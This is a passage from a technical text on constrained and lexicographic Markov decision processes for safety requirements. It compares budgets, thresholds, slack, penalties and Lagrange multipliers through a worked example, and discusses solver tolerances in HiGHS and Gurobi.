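A constraint is active at a solution if it holds with equality there (Hazewinkel, *Active constraint*, an encyclopedia entry), so a budget is active if the optimal policy spends all of it. Here, a budget is called binding if removing it would raise the optimal reward. *On Trivial and Binding Constraints in Programming Problems* instead uses "binding" for constraints that hold with equality, which are called active here. The paper calls a constraint trivial if removing it would not enlarge the feasible set, and notes that a trivial constraint can still be binding in the paper's sense.

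In the running example, a budget of 3 is active but not binding. The best policy costs exactly 3, but no policy costs more, so the budget excludes nothing.

A budget can also be binding without being active if the agent cannot randomise. In the earlier example, the cautious, moderate and bold policies cost 0, 2 and 5 and earn 1, 4 and 9. With a budget of 3, the moderate policy is optimal and leaves 1 unit unspent, yet removing the budget would raise the reward from 4 to 9. If the agent could randomise, it would do best to follow the bold policy with probability 3/5 and the cautious one otherwise, for an expected cost of exactly 3 and an expected reward of 5.8.

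Whether a budget is active can depend on which optimal policy the solver returns. If the risky action at A in the running example earned nothing and d were 2.5, an agent that always took the risk at B would earn 5, the maximum. It could take no risk at A, for a total cost of 2, or take the risk there half the time, for a total cost of 2.5. Both policies would be optimal, but only the second would make the budget active.

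The budget in this variant is not binding, but removing it would be unsafe because policies that exceed the threshold would become optimal. An agent could then take the risk at A every time and still earn the optimal reward of 5, at a cost of 3. The thresholded and constrained objectives both exclude such policies, so a designer who wants to preserve the optimal set should keep the budget.

### When a strict ranking matches a budget

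In the running example, the strict objective and the constrained problem have the same optimal policies only at d = 1. The strict objective does not use the budget d, so it earns 0 at every d. At d = 0.5 it still has an optimal policy, but the constrained problem has none. At any d above 1, the constrained problem lets the agent take some risk at B and earn more than 0.

The strict objective always gives the same policies as a budget of exactly C_min. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes strict ranking in nearly these terms, as maximising one signal and then, "subject to this constraint", the next. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) formulates this for any number of objectives as a sequence of constrained problems, each of which holds all earlier objectives at their best values.

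With randomised policies, the strict objective can match a budget above C_min only if no policy earns more than the strict optimum. Otherwise, mixing in a little of a higher-earning policy would raise the reward while staying within the budget. Without randomisation, the two can match even if another policy earns more. Among the cautious, moderate and bold policies, for example, the cautious one is optimal under the strict objective and under every budget from 0 up to, but not including, 2.

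These results help explain why Shakerinava and colleagues find that lexicographic MDPs have deterministic optimal policies, while CMDPs may not. A CMDP with a budget of exactly C_min never requires randomisation. No occupancy measure costs less than C_min, so the budget selects a face of the polytope of occupancy measures (possibly a single vertex) rather than cutting through it. Every vertex of that face is also a vertex of the whole polytope, and so corresponds to a deterministic policy. When the budget d is above C_min, randomisation may be necessary, and if it is, the thresholded objective requires it too.

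Shakerinava and colleagues trace the contrast to an axiom called Independence, which requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. Strict rankings satisfy this axiom, but CMDPs and thresholded rankings violate it. The running example shows the violation for a thresholded ranking at d = 1.5. The policy that is always safe beats the one that takes the risk only at B, because their costs of 1 and 2 clip to 1.5 and 2. Mixing each policy half and half with the always-safe policy leaves the always-safe policy unchanged, with reward 0, and gives the other a cost of 1.5 and a reward of 2.5. Their clipped costs are now equal, so the mixture wins on reward. The clipping that lets a ranking reproduce a budget therefore also makes it violate Independence, the property behind the good behaviour of strict rankings,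 so a designer shouldn't cite theorems about strict lexicographic MDPs to support a thresholded one.

### Constraints, penalties and rankings

In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues compare a constraint and a ranking with a penalty for risk. In their example, an agent must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. A path's cost is its length, and its risk is the portion that lies inside the region. The constraint minimises length with risk at most δ, the penalty minimises length plus λ times risk, and the ranking minimises risk first and then length.

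The ranking gives a path around the region, while the penalty gives a shorter path that goes partly through it. The constraint can give either path, depending on δ, and with δ = 0 it gives the same path as the ranking.

Suppose there are only two paths. The direct path is 10 metres long, with 2 metres inside the region, and the detour is 14 metres long and stays outside. The ranking and the constraint with δ = 0 both select the detour, but the constraint with δ = 2 selects the direct path.

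A limit of zero matches the ranking here because zero is the minimum attainable risk. If the region grew until the detour also had half a metre inside it, the ranking would still select the detour, but a constraint with δ = 0 would have no solution. The matching limit would be 0.5. A designer who writes "safety first" as a zero-risk constraint is therefore assuming that some policy avoids risk altogether, which may be true for a path on a map but is unlikely for a car in traffic.

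In the comparison, the penalised agent crosses the region only because the penalty is too small. With the two original paths, the direct one has a penalised length of 10 + 2λ, so the detour is better once λ exceeds 2. In the running example, let p_A and p_B again be the probabilities of taking the risk at A and B. Maximising R − λC then means maximising (2 − λ)p_A + (5 − λ)p_B, apart from a constant, so with any λ above 5 the agent avoids both risks, as it would under the strict ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

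The necessary penalty depends on the rewards. If the reward for the risky action at B rose from 10 to 100, λ would have to exceed 50. An agent trained with λ = 6 would start taking the risk at B every time, while one with a strict ranking or a budget of 1 would remain safe. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa make a related complaint that, when an agent learns without a model of its environment, designers have to find penalty weights by trial and error during training and retrain the agent if the limit changes.

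## Several ranked thresholds and allowances for slack

Designers often rank more than one requirement above reward. For example, a delivery robot may have to keep expected damage low and also deliver most of its parcels. The test for a single threshold extends to several ranked thresholds, but whether any policy can meet a threshold may depend on the thresholds ranked above it.

### One constrained problem after another

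Suppose there are K objectives, with reward last. Write the others as costs C₁, C₂ and so on, in order of importance, with thresholds d₁, d₂ and so on. (A requirement to deliver at least some number of parcels becomes a cost by a change of sign.) The thresholded ranking then takes K linear programs:

1. Minimise C₁ over all policies. Call the minimum m₁, and let the limit b₁ be the larger of d₁ and m₁.
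2. Minimise C₂ over the policies with C₁ ≤ b₁. Call the minimum m₂, and let b₂ be the larger of d₂ and m₂.
3. Continue down the list, keeping every earlier limit in force.
4. Maximise R subject to all the limits.

The argument for a single threshold applies at each stage, so the policies still tied after comparing cost i are those within the first i budgets. The ranking therefore has the same optimal policies as a constrained problem with budgets b₁, b₂ and so on.

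In *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (2015), Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed a sequence of this kind for rankings with slack, and Miura and colleagues later adopted it. It differs from the steps above only in the limit, which is mᵢ + δᵢ instead of max(dᵢ, mᵢ). The slack δᵢ is how far objective i may fall short of its best value so that a lower-ranked objective can improve.

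Earlier that year, Wray and colleagues had noted that constrained MDPs can express slack and may be the more general model. The sequence supports this, since it turns a ranked problem into a constrained problem whose budgets come from solving other constrained problems.

### When the order matters

Tercan and Prabhu observe that the order of the thresholds does not matter when some policy can meet them all. In that case, no minimum mᵢ in the steps above exceeds dᵢ, so each limit bᵢ equals dᵢ. We can check whether such a policy exists by solving one linear program that maximises reward with all the original thresholds as budgets. If it has a solution, that solution is optimal for every order.

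If no policy satisfies every threshold, then in any order some stage has a minimum above its threshold, and the order can determine which requirement is violated.

Suppose that in the running example the risky action delivers a parcel and the safe action does not. The agent reaches A and B half the time each, so its probability of delivering is D = (p_A + p_B)/2. Its cost is C = 1 + p_A + p_B, which equals 1 + 2D for every policy. A designer who wants a cost of at most 2 and a delivery probability of at least 0.75 can't have both, because a delivery probability of 0.75 requires a cost of 2.5, and a cost of at most 2 limits the delivery probability to 0.5.

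With cost first, the limit on C is 2. The next program maximises D within that limit and gets 0.5, which becomes the limit on D. All policies with p_A + p_B = 1 tie, and the one with the highest reward takes the risk only at B. With delivery first, some policies reach 0.75, so that is the limit on D. The lowest cost among policies that meet this limit is 2.5. The remaining policies have p_A + p_B = 1.5, and the best of them takes the risk always at B and half the time at A.

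| Ranking | p_A | p_B | C | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ≤ 2, then D ≥ 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| D ≥ 0.75, then C ≤ 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 6 |
| C ≤ 2 and D ≥ 0.5, either order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |

Lowering the delivery threshold to 0.5 removes the conflict, and both orders then give a reward of 5.

Simulated robots show the same dependence on order. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, modified a planner that samples many candidate plans, keeps the best few and samples again near those. The modified planner, TierCEM, filters the candidates by each constraint in turn, most important first. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining candidate, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least. The constraints apply to single planned trajectories rather than expected totals, but the ranking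 works in much the same way.

In one test, a lane led from the start to the goal through a forbidden region, so a robot could reach the goal only by leaving the lane or crossing the region. TierCEM ranked progress first and was tested with the other two constraints, staying in the lane and avoiding the region, in each order. In all 20 runs for each order, it reached the goal, satisfied the higher-ranked of these two constraints and violated the lower-ranked one. A planner that added both constraints to its score with equal weights also reached the goal every time, but it entered the forbidden region in all 20 runs in which avoiding it was meant to outrank staying in the lane. Separately tuned weights did as well as TierCEM, but the researchers had to swap them whenever they swapped the priorities.

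The task's rank also mattered. When progress was ranked last, TierCEM could satisfy both spatial constraints by standing still. A planner that looks for feasible plans before considering the task could do the same, and it never reached the goal in 40 runs.

In a second test, a robot had to push a block to a target. When the target was near, the feasibility-first planner satisfied both spatial constraints with about the same final error as TierCEM, but TierCEM violated different constraints depending on their order. Order is irrelevant for optimal solutions when every requirement can hold at once, but a sampling planner may not find an optimal solution. As Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the target farther away, the feasibility-first planner fell increasingly short of it, while TierCEM kept moving toward it by violating the lower-ranked constraint.

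### A requirement that no policy can meet

Dropping a requirement that a program shows to be out of reach can change the optimal policy, because the ranking still rewards coming closer to a threshold that no policy attains.

Suppose only deliveries at A count, so that the delivery probability is p_A/2, and keep the threshold of 0.75. The agent reaches A only half the time, so no policy exceeds 0.5, whatever its cost. Clipping at 0.75 therefore changes none of these values, and a higher probability still ranks above a lower one. With cost ranked first, the agent must keep p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Maximising p_A/2 within that limit gives p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, for a reward of 2. If the designer drops the delivery requirement, the agent takes its risk at B, earns 5 and delivers nothing at A. The ranking places that policy below the first one because the two tie on clipped cost, and the first has a higher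 delivery probability, which ranks above reward.

The order makes no difference in this case. If delivery is ranked first, p_A must be 1, the lowest cost is then 2, and the agent again avoids the risk at B. So the order can matter when requirements conflict, but it doesn't always.

This is relevant to a shortcut that Tercan and Prabhu outline for lists of thresholds that no policy can satisfy in full. They describe the main task as finding the largest k such that some policy meets the k most important thresholds together. One can find k by adding thresholds one at a time until the constrained problem becomes infeasible, or by binary search. They do not spell out what to do next, and maximising reward subject to those k thresholds alone would be a mistake. In the example just given, where k is 1, doing so would give a reward of 5 instead of 2.

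With the original delivery probability D, the shortcut happens to work when cost comes first, because the policy with the highest reward also delivers as much as the cost limit allows. It fails when delivery comes first, because only the delivery threshold then remains. The agent takes both risks, at a cost of 3, whereas the ranking would have kept the cost to 2.5. Because the cost target of 2 can't quite be met, it no longer limits the agent at all.

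Once k is found, the repair is to minimise cost k + 1 within the first k thresholds and add the attained value as a limit, as the sequential procedure does, then resume the search further down the list. Tercan and Prabhu's definition of the ranking requires this. On related grounds, they criticise an earlier method by Uchibe and Doya for ignoring the constraints' rank. When that method can't find a direction that respects all the constraints, it sets aside the most violated ones.

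TierCEM optimises the constraint that blocks it, but ignores everything ranked below that constraint until the next round of sampling. In the running example with C ≤ 2 and then D ≥ 0.75, an exact solver following the same rule would stop with all the policies that have p_A + p_B = 1. Their rewards range from 2 to 5, and the rule would not favour the policies with higher rewards. The full procedure continues to the end of the list, where it chooses among these policies by reward.

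### Slack measured from the best attainable value

Wray and colleagues introduced slack because a strict order can be too rigid. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner ranks using those roads first and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, it ranks travel time first, but slack lets it choose a slightly slower route on which the car does more of the driving.

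Slack and thresholds are two ways to specify how much of an objective is enough. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a slack, "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could", with a threshold, "in 30 minutes". If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the slack allows 24 minutes and the threshold allows 30. If roadworks then raise the fastest time to 35 minutes, the slack allows 42 minutes, but no route meets the threshold.

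For a fixed model and order, thresholds and slacks can reproduce each other, because a slack of δᵢ gives the same limit as a threshold of mᵢ + δᵢ. In the running example, C_min is 1, so a slack of 1 on cost is the same as a threshold of 2, and both give a reward of 5. They stop being equivalent when the model changes. Suppose the unavoidable cost at the start rose from 1 to 3. With a slack of 1, the agent would still take the risk at B every time, for a total cost of 4. With a threshold of 2, which it could no longer meet, it would take no risks and keep the cost at 3.

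The main decision for a safety requirement is whether to use slack or a threshold. Slack limits the harm that the agent may add for the sake of lower-ranked objectives, whereas an attainable threshold limits total harm. In a more dangerous environment, more harm is unavoidable, so slack permits more total harm and a threshold leaves less room for added harm.

Unlike a fixed budget, slack cannot make the problem infeasible, because the limit mᵢ + δᵢ is never below the attained minimum. Miura and colleagues conclude that slack suits problems where nobody knows a sensible budget in advance, because they assume an acceptable loss is easier to state than an acceptable total. They grant that other problems are easier to specify with budgets.

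Even a relative limit can be infeasible if it is set from the wrong baseline. In one of Miura and colleagues' test problems, a vehicle searches for a survivor. The original version limited fuel to half of what the vehicle would burn if time were the only objective, which might not be enough to complete the rescue. Miura and colleagues recast the problem with slack, ranking rescue time first and fuel second.

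With three or more objectives, the best value of each one depends on the slack allowed on those ranked above it. The minimum m₂ is the lowest second cost among policies within the first limit, not among all policies. More slack on a higher-ranked objective can therefore worsen a lower-ranked one. Suppose policy X has costs of 0, 5 and 1 on three ranked objectives, and policy Y has costs of 1, 0 and 9. With no slack, X is optimal because it has the lower first cost. If the first objective alone has a slack of 1, Y becomes admissible and lowers the minimum second cost to 0. This rules out X, so the third cost rises from 1 to 9.

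Miura and colleagues give this effect as one reason why results can fluctuate as slack grows. Absolute thresholds avoid it as long as some policy meets them all. Loosening them then only adds policies to choose from, so the last objective can't get worse. For example, with a second threshold of 5, raising the first from 0 to 1 lets X and Y tie on both, and X is still chosen for its lower third cost.

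Slack can also make randomisation necessary, even though a strict ranking never does. In an example from Miura and colleagues, two paths lead from the start to the goal. The upper path has a first cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the lower path has the reverse. The best first cost is 0, so a slack of 0.3 limits the expected first cost to 0.3. The optimal policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3 and the upper one with probability 0.7, for an expected second cost of 0.7. A deterministic policy has to take the upper path, at a second cost of 1.

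The slack acts here as a budget above C_min. Wray and colleagues' original algorithm allots slack to each state separately and returns a deterministic policy, so it can't find the mixture. In the rescue problem, Miura and colleagues found that the algorithm's results jumped as they increased the slack, while the optimal randomised policies traded rescue time against fuel more gradually.

### Numerical tolerance as unintended slack

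Computers solve each program only approximately, so some slack enters even when the designer wants none. In the running example, suppose a strict ranking has found C_min = 1 and the second program allows any cost up to 1.01. The agent can then take the risk at B with probability 0.01, which raises the reward from 0 to 0.05. That is harmless here, but the gain grows with the reward for the risky action. If that reward were 1,000 instead of 10, the same tolerance would add 5.

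How strict a tolerance is also depends on the units of the cost. Suppose the cost is the probability of a fatal collision on a trip, and the lowest attainable value is one in ten million. A tolerance of one in a million would then allow eleven times the minimum risk. Measuring the cost in fatal collisions per million trips makes the same numerical tolerance a million times stricter.

An error in the other direction tightens the limit. For the first objective, Miura and colleagues use search algorithms that stop when their estimate is within ε of the optimum, with ε = 0.01 in the experiments. The estimate is a lower bound, so the next limit may be too low by as much as ε, and the policy may leave that much of the slack unused. In practice, their results matched those of the exact linear programs. The smallest slack they report in their timing tests was 0.1, ten times ε. With no slack, a limit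 even slightly below the true minimum would make the second program infeasible, unless the solver's tolerance made up the difference.

Some linear programming solvers carry out the whole sequence automatically, but their tolerance settings do not all mean the same thing. According to *Further features* in its documentation, the solver HiGHS adds a constraint after each stage, as the procedure above does. If the minimum f is not negative, the next stage must keep that objective at or below the smaller of f + a and f(1 + r), where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. When f is 0, the relative tolerance therefore allows no slack, even if the absolute tolerance would. Setting either tolerance to a negative value switches it off. HiGHS returns no dual information for linear programs with several objectives, so a designer who wants the Lagrange multiplier has to set up the last program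 separately.

On linear programs, the commercial solver Gurobi freezes some variables instead of limiting the earlier objective directly, as its *Multiple Objectives* documentation explains. It freezes those whose reduced cost is larger than the tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default. The reduced cost of a variable that is currently zero is the rate at which the objective would worsen if that variable rose. The documentation warns that users cannot tell from the tolerance how far the earlier objective may worsen.

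In the running example, x(A,risky) and x(B,risky) are both zero after the first stage, and each has a reduced cost of 2 because replacing a safe action with a risky one adds 2 to the cost. A designer who wants a slack of 1, and so a cost of 2 and a reward of 5, might set the tolerance to 1. Under Gurobi's rule, both variables would then stay frozen, for a reward of 0. A tolerance of 2 would free both, and the agent would take both risks at a cost of 3, so no tolerance gives the intended cost of 2.

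Luiz, a Gurobi user, ran into this problem and took it for a bug in *Apparent bug using degradation in hierarchical multi objectives*, a post on Gurobi's support forum. Luiz's program first minimises x + y subject to 2x + y ≥ 10 and then minimises x. The first stage gives x = 5 and y = 0, for a total of 5. With a tolerance of 1, Luiz expected the second stage to stop at x = 4 and y = 2, for a total of 6. Gurobi returned x = 0 and y = 10, for a total of 10. The reduced cost of y was 0.5, below the tolerance of 1, so y was free to rise by 10 units, and each unit added 0.5 to the total.

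Replies on the forum suggest adding a dummy binary variable, which makes Gurobi treat the problem as an integer program and limit the objective itself, though this may slow it down. IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* describes a similar method of freezing variables in CPLEX, so the same caution applies. Writing each stage as a separate program, with an explicit row Cᵢ ≤ mᵢ + δᵢ, avoids the difficulty in any solver.

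Even an explicit row is enforced only to within a tolerance. In a discussion begun by lahlou aziz (2017), *What is the difference between blended approach in Gurobi and linear scalarization*, another user asked how to stop the first objective from worsening at all. Tobias Achterberg of Gurobi replied that the row protecting it has the same feasibility tolerance as any other constraint, again 0.000001 by default. In the running example, that would be worth 0.000005 of reward.

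## What the Lagrange multiplier shows and what it cannot select

A penalty on cost can sometimes replace a budget. Changing the reward to r − λc and removing the budget constraint turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. A natural choice of λ is the linear program's Lagrange multiplier for the budget constraint, which is also the rate at which extra budget would raise the best reward. But the penalised problem can have more solutions than the constrained one, and some of them may exceed the budget. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the best-reward curve at d.

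### Where the price comes from

Take any policy within the budget and any λ ≥ 0. Since d − C is not negative,

R ≤ R + λ(d − C) = (R − λC) + λd.

The highest value of R − λC over all policies, plus λd, is therefore an upper bound on the reward achievable within the budget. The dual program minimizes this bound over λ.

To write it as a linear program, give each state s a number W(s) and require, for every state and action,

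W(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. These inequalities make W(s) at least as large as the best penalised total from s. The dual program is

minimise Σ μ(s)W(s) + λd

subject to the inequalities and λ ≥ 0. Tercan and Ozay write the same program for safety returns that must be at least τ, so their objective has −λτ where this one has λd.

Let g(s,a) be the amount by which the left side of the inequality for s and a exceeds the right. Multiplying each g(s,a) by x(s,a), adding up and using the flow equations gives

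[Σ μ(s)W(s) + λd] − R = λ(d − C) + Σ x(s,a) g(s,a).

No term on the right can be negative. By the duality theorem of linear programming, if the constrained problem has a solution, so does the dual, and their optimal values are equal. The left side is then zero at the optimum, so every term on the right must be zero too. These conditions are called complementary slackness:

- λ(d − C) = 0, so if the price is positive, an optimal policy spends the whole budget.
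- x(s,a) g(s,a) = 0, so in every state it visits, the agent takes only actions that are best for the penalised reward.

Conversely, a policy within the budget that meets both conditions closes the gap between its reward and the upper bound, so it must be optimal. This gives an exact description of the optimal set:

**If λ is an optimal multiplier, the constrained optima are the policies that maximise R − λC, have C ≤ d and, if λ > 0, spend exactly d.**

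The penalised problem keeps only the requirement to maximise R − λC.

In the running example, W(A) must be at least 0 for the safe action and at least 4 − 2λ for the risky one. The bounds for W(B) are 0 and 10 − 2λ, and W(start) must be at least −λ + ½W(A) + ½W(B). With each number as small as possible, the dual becomes

minimise λ(d − 1) + max(0, 2 − λ) + max(0, 5 − λ) over λ ≥ 0.

At d = 1.5, this expression is 4 for λ = 2, 2.5 for λ = 5 and 3 for λ = 6. The minimum is 2.5, which is the best reward for that budget. At d = 0.5, the expression falls without limit as λ grows, because no policy meets the budget.

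### The best-reward curve

The best-reward curve R*(d) starts at d = C_min and never falls, because a larger budget only adds policies to choose from. It is also concave, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never rises above it. Suppose the agent chooses at random, at the start, between optimal policies for two budgets. Its expected reward is the average of the two best rewards, weighted by the probabilities of the choice, and its expected cost is at most the average of the two budgets with the same weights. The best reward at that average budget is therefore at least the average reward.

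The curve is made of straight pieces because it follows the upper edge of the polygon of achievable costs and rewards, and then stays flat. In the running example,

- R*(d) = 5(d − 1) for d from 1 to 2,
- R*(d) = 5 + 2(d − 2) for d from 2 to 3,
- R*(d) = 7 for d above 3.

We can compute the whole curve without trying every budget. We start with its two ends, which are the highest-reward policy at cost C_min and the lowest-cost policy that earns the maximum reward. We set λ to the slope of the line between them and maximise R − λC, which is an ordinary MDP. If some policy scores higher than the two ends, it lies above the line, so we add its cost and reward as a new point and repeat the step on either side of it. Otherwise, the segment between the two ends is part of the curve.

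In the example, the ends are (1, 0) and (3, 7), so the first λ is the slope between them, 3.5. Both ends score −3.5, but taking the risk only at B scores 5 − 3.5 × 2 = −2, so (2, 5) is a new point. The lines joining it to the ends have slopes of 5 and 2, and no policy lies above either line, so the curve is complete. If every new point is a corner, a curve with n corners, including the ends, requires solving 2n − 3 such problems after the ends are found. A designer with one budget in mind can solve fewer by searching only the side of each new point that contains that budget.

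Some models have enough structure that no MDP needs to be solved. Luo and Pappas study when a sensor should send its estimate over an unreliable channel. Every corner of the trade-off between the objectives corresponds to a threshold policy, so they can compute the trade-off exactly from these policies.

### Multipliers as slopes

In the dual program, d appears only in the objective. A dual solution for budget d therefore still satisfies the dual constraints for any other budget d′, and it gives the upper bound

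R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ(d′ − d).

In other words, the line of slope λ through the curve at d never passes below the curve. Conversely, any non-negative λ with this property is optimal. A policy of cost C earns at most R*(C), which is at most R*(d) + λ(C − d), so no policy scores more than R*(d) − λd on R − λC. The dual bound for this λ therefore equals R*(d).

On a straight stretch, only the line along the stretch has this property, so the multiplier is the stretch's slope. At a corner, the multiplier can be any slope between those of the two stretches that meet there, inclusive. The next table lists the multipliers in the running example and compares the two problems' solutions.

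| Budget d | Optimal multipliers | Constrained optimum | Policies that maximise R − λC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and above | p_A = 0, p_B = 0 | the same if λ > 5 |
| between 1 and 2 | 5 | p_A = 0, p_B = d − 1 | p_A = 0, any p_B |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | p_A = 0, p_B = 1 | the same if 2 < λ < 5 |
| between 2 and 3 | 2 | p_A = d − 2, p_B = 1 | any p_A, p_B = 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | p_A = 1, p_B = 1 | the same if λ < 2 |
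| above 3 | 0 | p_A = 1, p_B = 1 | the same |

When a whole interval of multipliers is optimal, a solver still returns only one, which is easy to misread. At d = 2, raising the budget by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the reward, but lowering it by 0.1 subtracts 0.5, so a multiplier of 5 would describe only the loss. At d = 3, a solver may return 2 even though the budget is not binding. Solving again with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller budget gives the slope of the optimal reward on each side of the current budget.

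The upper bound helps a designer estimate how much reward a looser budget might add. Tercan and Ozay derive it as part of a method for bounding the best reward under other starting distributions, and note that it also covers changed thresholds. The solution at d = 1.5, where λ = 5, implies that the reward is at most 5 with a budget of 2 and at most 10 with a budget of 3. The first bound is exact, but the second is higher than the true value of 7 because the curve becomes less steep after d = 2.

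### Corners and straight stretches

At a corner, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal set for any λ strictly inside the interval. Every constrained optimum maximises R − λC, by complementary slackness. Conversely, suppose a policy maximises R − λC but has C > d. Its reward is R*(d) + λ(C − d). A slightly smaller multiplier λ′ also lies in the interval, so the reward can be at most R*(d) + λ′(C − d), which is less, a contradiction. If C < d, a slightly larger multiplier gives the same contradiction. So every maximiser has C = d and earns R*(d).

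In the running example with d = 2, an agent with a penalty of λ = 3 per unit of cost takes the risky action at B and the safe action at A, as the budget requires. At the endpoints of the interval, ties can make other policies optimal too. With λ = 5, for instance, the agent is indifferent between the two actions at B.

On a straight stretch, the interval shrinks to a single number and this tie is unavoidable. At d = 1.5 the multiplier is 5, and the penalised objective is

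R − 5C = −5 − 3p_A.

The best choice is p_A = 0, but the score does not depend on p_B. An agent that never takes the risk at B has a cost of 1, half a unit under budget, and one that always takes it has a cost of 2, half a unit over. Both score −5, the same as the constrained optimum, which takes the risk half the time. Changing λ does not select that optimum, because at 4.99 the agent always takes the risk at B and at 5.01 it never does.

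Szepesvári makes the general argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that solving the MDP with the merged reward may not solve the constrained problem, even with the right multiplier. Every such MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem may have only randomised ones. The constrained optimum maximises the merged reward, but so do other policies, and the merged reward gives no way to choose between them. When the optimum has to randomise, the maximisers include a line segment of occupancy measures.

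The post's two-state example shows that the merged reward may not distinguish an optimal policy from one that violates the constraint. From the left state, an agent can stay or move right. Staying earns 0 on both the main reward and the safety reward, and moving earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the safety reward. An agent that starts in the right state earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected safety reward must be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, its optimal policy is to stay there with probability 2/3, for an expected main reward of 0.5. The multiplier is 1, so the merged reward for moving is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for staying. Every policy is therefore optimal for the merged reward, including those that violate the constraint.

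Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still play each move a third of the time, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own. In a constrained problem, the player who chooses the multiplier λ has Bob's role. At d = 1.5 in the running example, that player gains by raising λ above 5 if the agent always takes the risk at B, and by lowering λ if the agent never takes it. Among the maximisers, only taking the risk half the time gives that player no reason to change λ.

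The multiplier is still a good way to find that policy. Maximising R − 5C identifies the two deterministic policies at the ends of the segment, with costs 1 and 2. Requiring a cost of exactly 1.5 then determines how to mix them. A linear program that keeps the budget constraint also finds this mixture.

Without randomisation, any choice of penalty λ may fail to select the optimal policy. The cautious, moderate and bold policies cost 0, 2 and 5 and earn 1, 4 and 9. The moderate policy is optimal for a budget of 3 without mixing, but no penalty selects it. The bold policy has a higher penalised return for every λ below 5/3, and the cautious one does for every λ above 3/2. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every λ.

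### A penalty that starts at the budget

A different kind of penalty does recover the constrained optima on a straight stretch. Instead of charging for all cost, charge only for expected cost above the budget:

maximise R − k max(0, C − d).

If k is larger than some optimal multiplier λ, this problem has the same optimal set as the constrained one. Policies within the budget have no penalty, so the best of them score R*(d). A policy with C > d has reward at most R*(d) + λ(C − d), and its penalty k(C − d) is larger than the extra reward, so it scores less than R*(d). At d = 1.5 and k = 6, always taking the risk at B scores 5 − 3 = 2, and taking it half the time scores 2.5. At k = 5 the two policies tie, so k must be strictly larger than λ.

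Since max(0, C − d) equals max(C, d) − d, the policies that maximise R − k max(0, C − d) also maximise R − k max(C, d). The second objective is a weighted version of the thresholded ranking, with the clipped cost from that ranking's first stage. It selects the same policies as the ranking, even when no policy meets the threshold, as long as k exceeds the smallest optimal multiplier at the effective budget. At d = 0.5 in the example, any k above 5 selects the policy that is safe in both states.

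This penalty depends on the expected total, so it cannot be written as a reward for each step. Luo and Pappas point out that nonlinear combinations of objectives break the additivity that dynamic programming relies on. A linear program can handle the penalty by reusing the variable u, which stands for max(C, d) in the thresholded program, and maximising R − ku. This solves the thresholded problem in one stage instead of two, but only if the designer already has a safe value for k.

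### Strict ranking as the endpoint

Setting the budget to C_min reproduces the strict ranking, but then no policy has a cost below the budget. The constrained problem therefore fails Slater's condition, a common requirement that at least one policy be strictly within the budget.

Slater's condition keeps the multipliers bounded. Suppose some policy π₀ costs s less than the budget. The slope property gives R(π₀) ≤ R*(d) − λs, so

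λ ≤ (R*(d) − R(π₀)) / s.

At d = 1.5 in the running example, the always-safe policy has s = 0.5 and earns 0, so λ can be at most 2.5/0.5 = 5. At d = 1, no policy has a positive s, so λ has no such upper bound, and every λ ≥ 5 is an optimal multiplier.

Linear-programming duality still holds, since it requires only that the constrained problem have a solution. The unbounded multipliers are useful here, because the strict ranking and the penalised problem have the same optimal policies for every λ inside the interval. In the running example, any λ above 5 therefore reproduces the ranking. Every finite discounted MDP has such penalties, because its best-reward curve starts with a straight segment of finite slope, and any λ greater than that slope gives exactly the policies that are optimal under the strict ranking.

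Operations researchers have long studied when weights can replace a strict ranking of objectives, which they call "preemptive". Examples include *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) and *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983). In practice, it is hard to choose a large enough weight without first computing the curve.

A recent paper gives an explicit formula. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study robust MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent maximises its worst-case expected reward. They express the steps of an algorithm for this problem as a long list of ranked linear objectives over one polytope. They then merge the list into a single weighted sum in which each objective's weight is W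 times that of the next, with

W = 2AV D² + 2.

Here A is the number of state-action pairs, V is a bound on the values, and D is a bound on the common denominator of each vertex's coordinates.

The proof compares two vertices at the first objective where they differ. The objectives have whole-number coefficients, so the difference is a fraction with a denominator of at most D² and a size of at least 1/D². On each later objective, the vertices differ by at most 2AV. Relative to the first difference, the later ones have weights 1/W, 1/W² and so on, so they add up to at most 2AV/(W − 1). This is less than 1/D², too little to reverse the order. The weighted sum and the ranking therefore have the same best vertices. Since all other optimal solutions are mixtures of these vertices, the two optimal sets are equal.

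This kind of argument can give weights far larger than necessary. In the running example, the coordinates of every vertex are multiples of ½, so D = 2 and any two different costs differ by at least ¼. Rewards differ by at most 7, so a penalty above 28 must reproduce the ranking, but any penalty above 5 would be enough.

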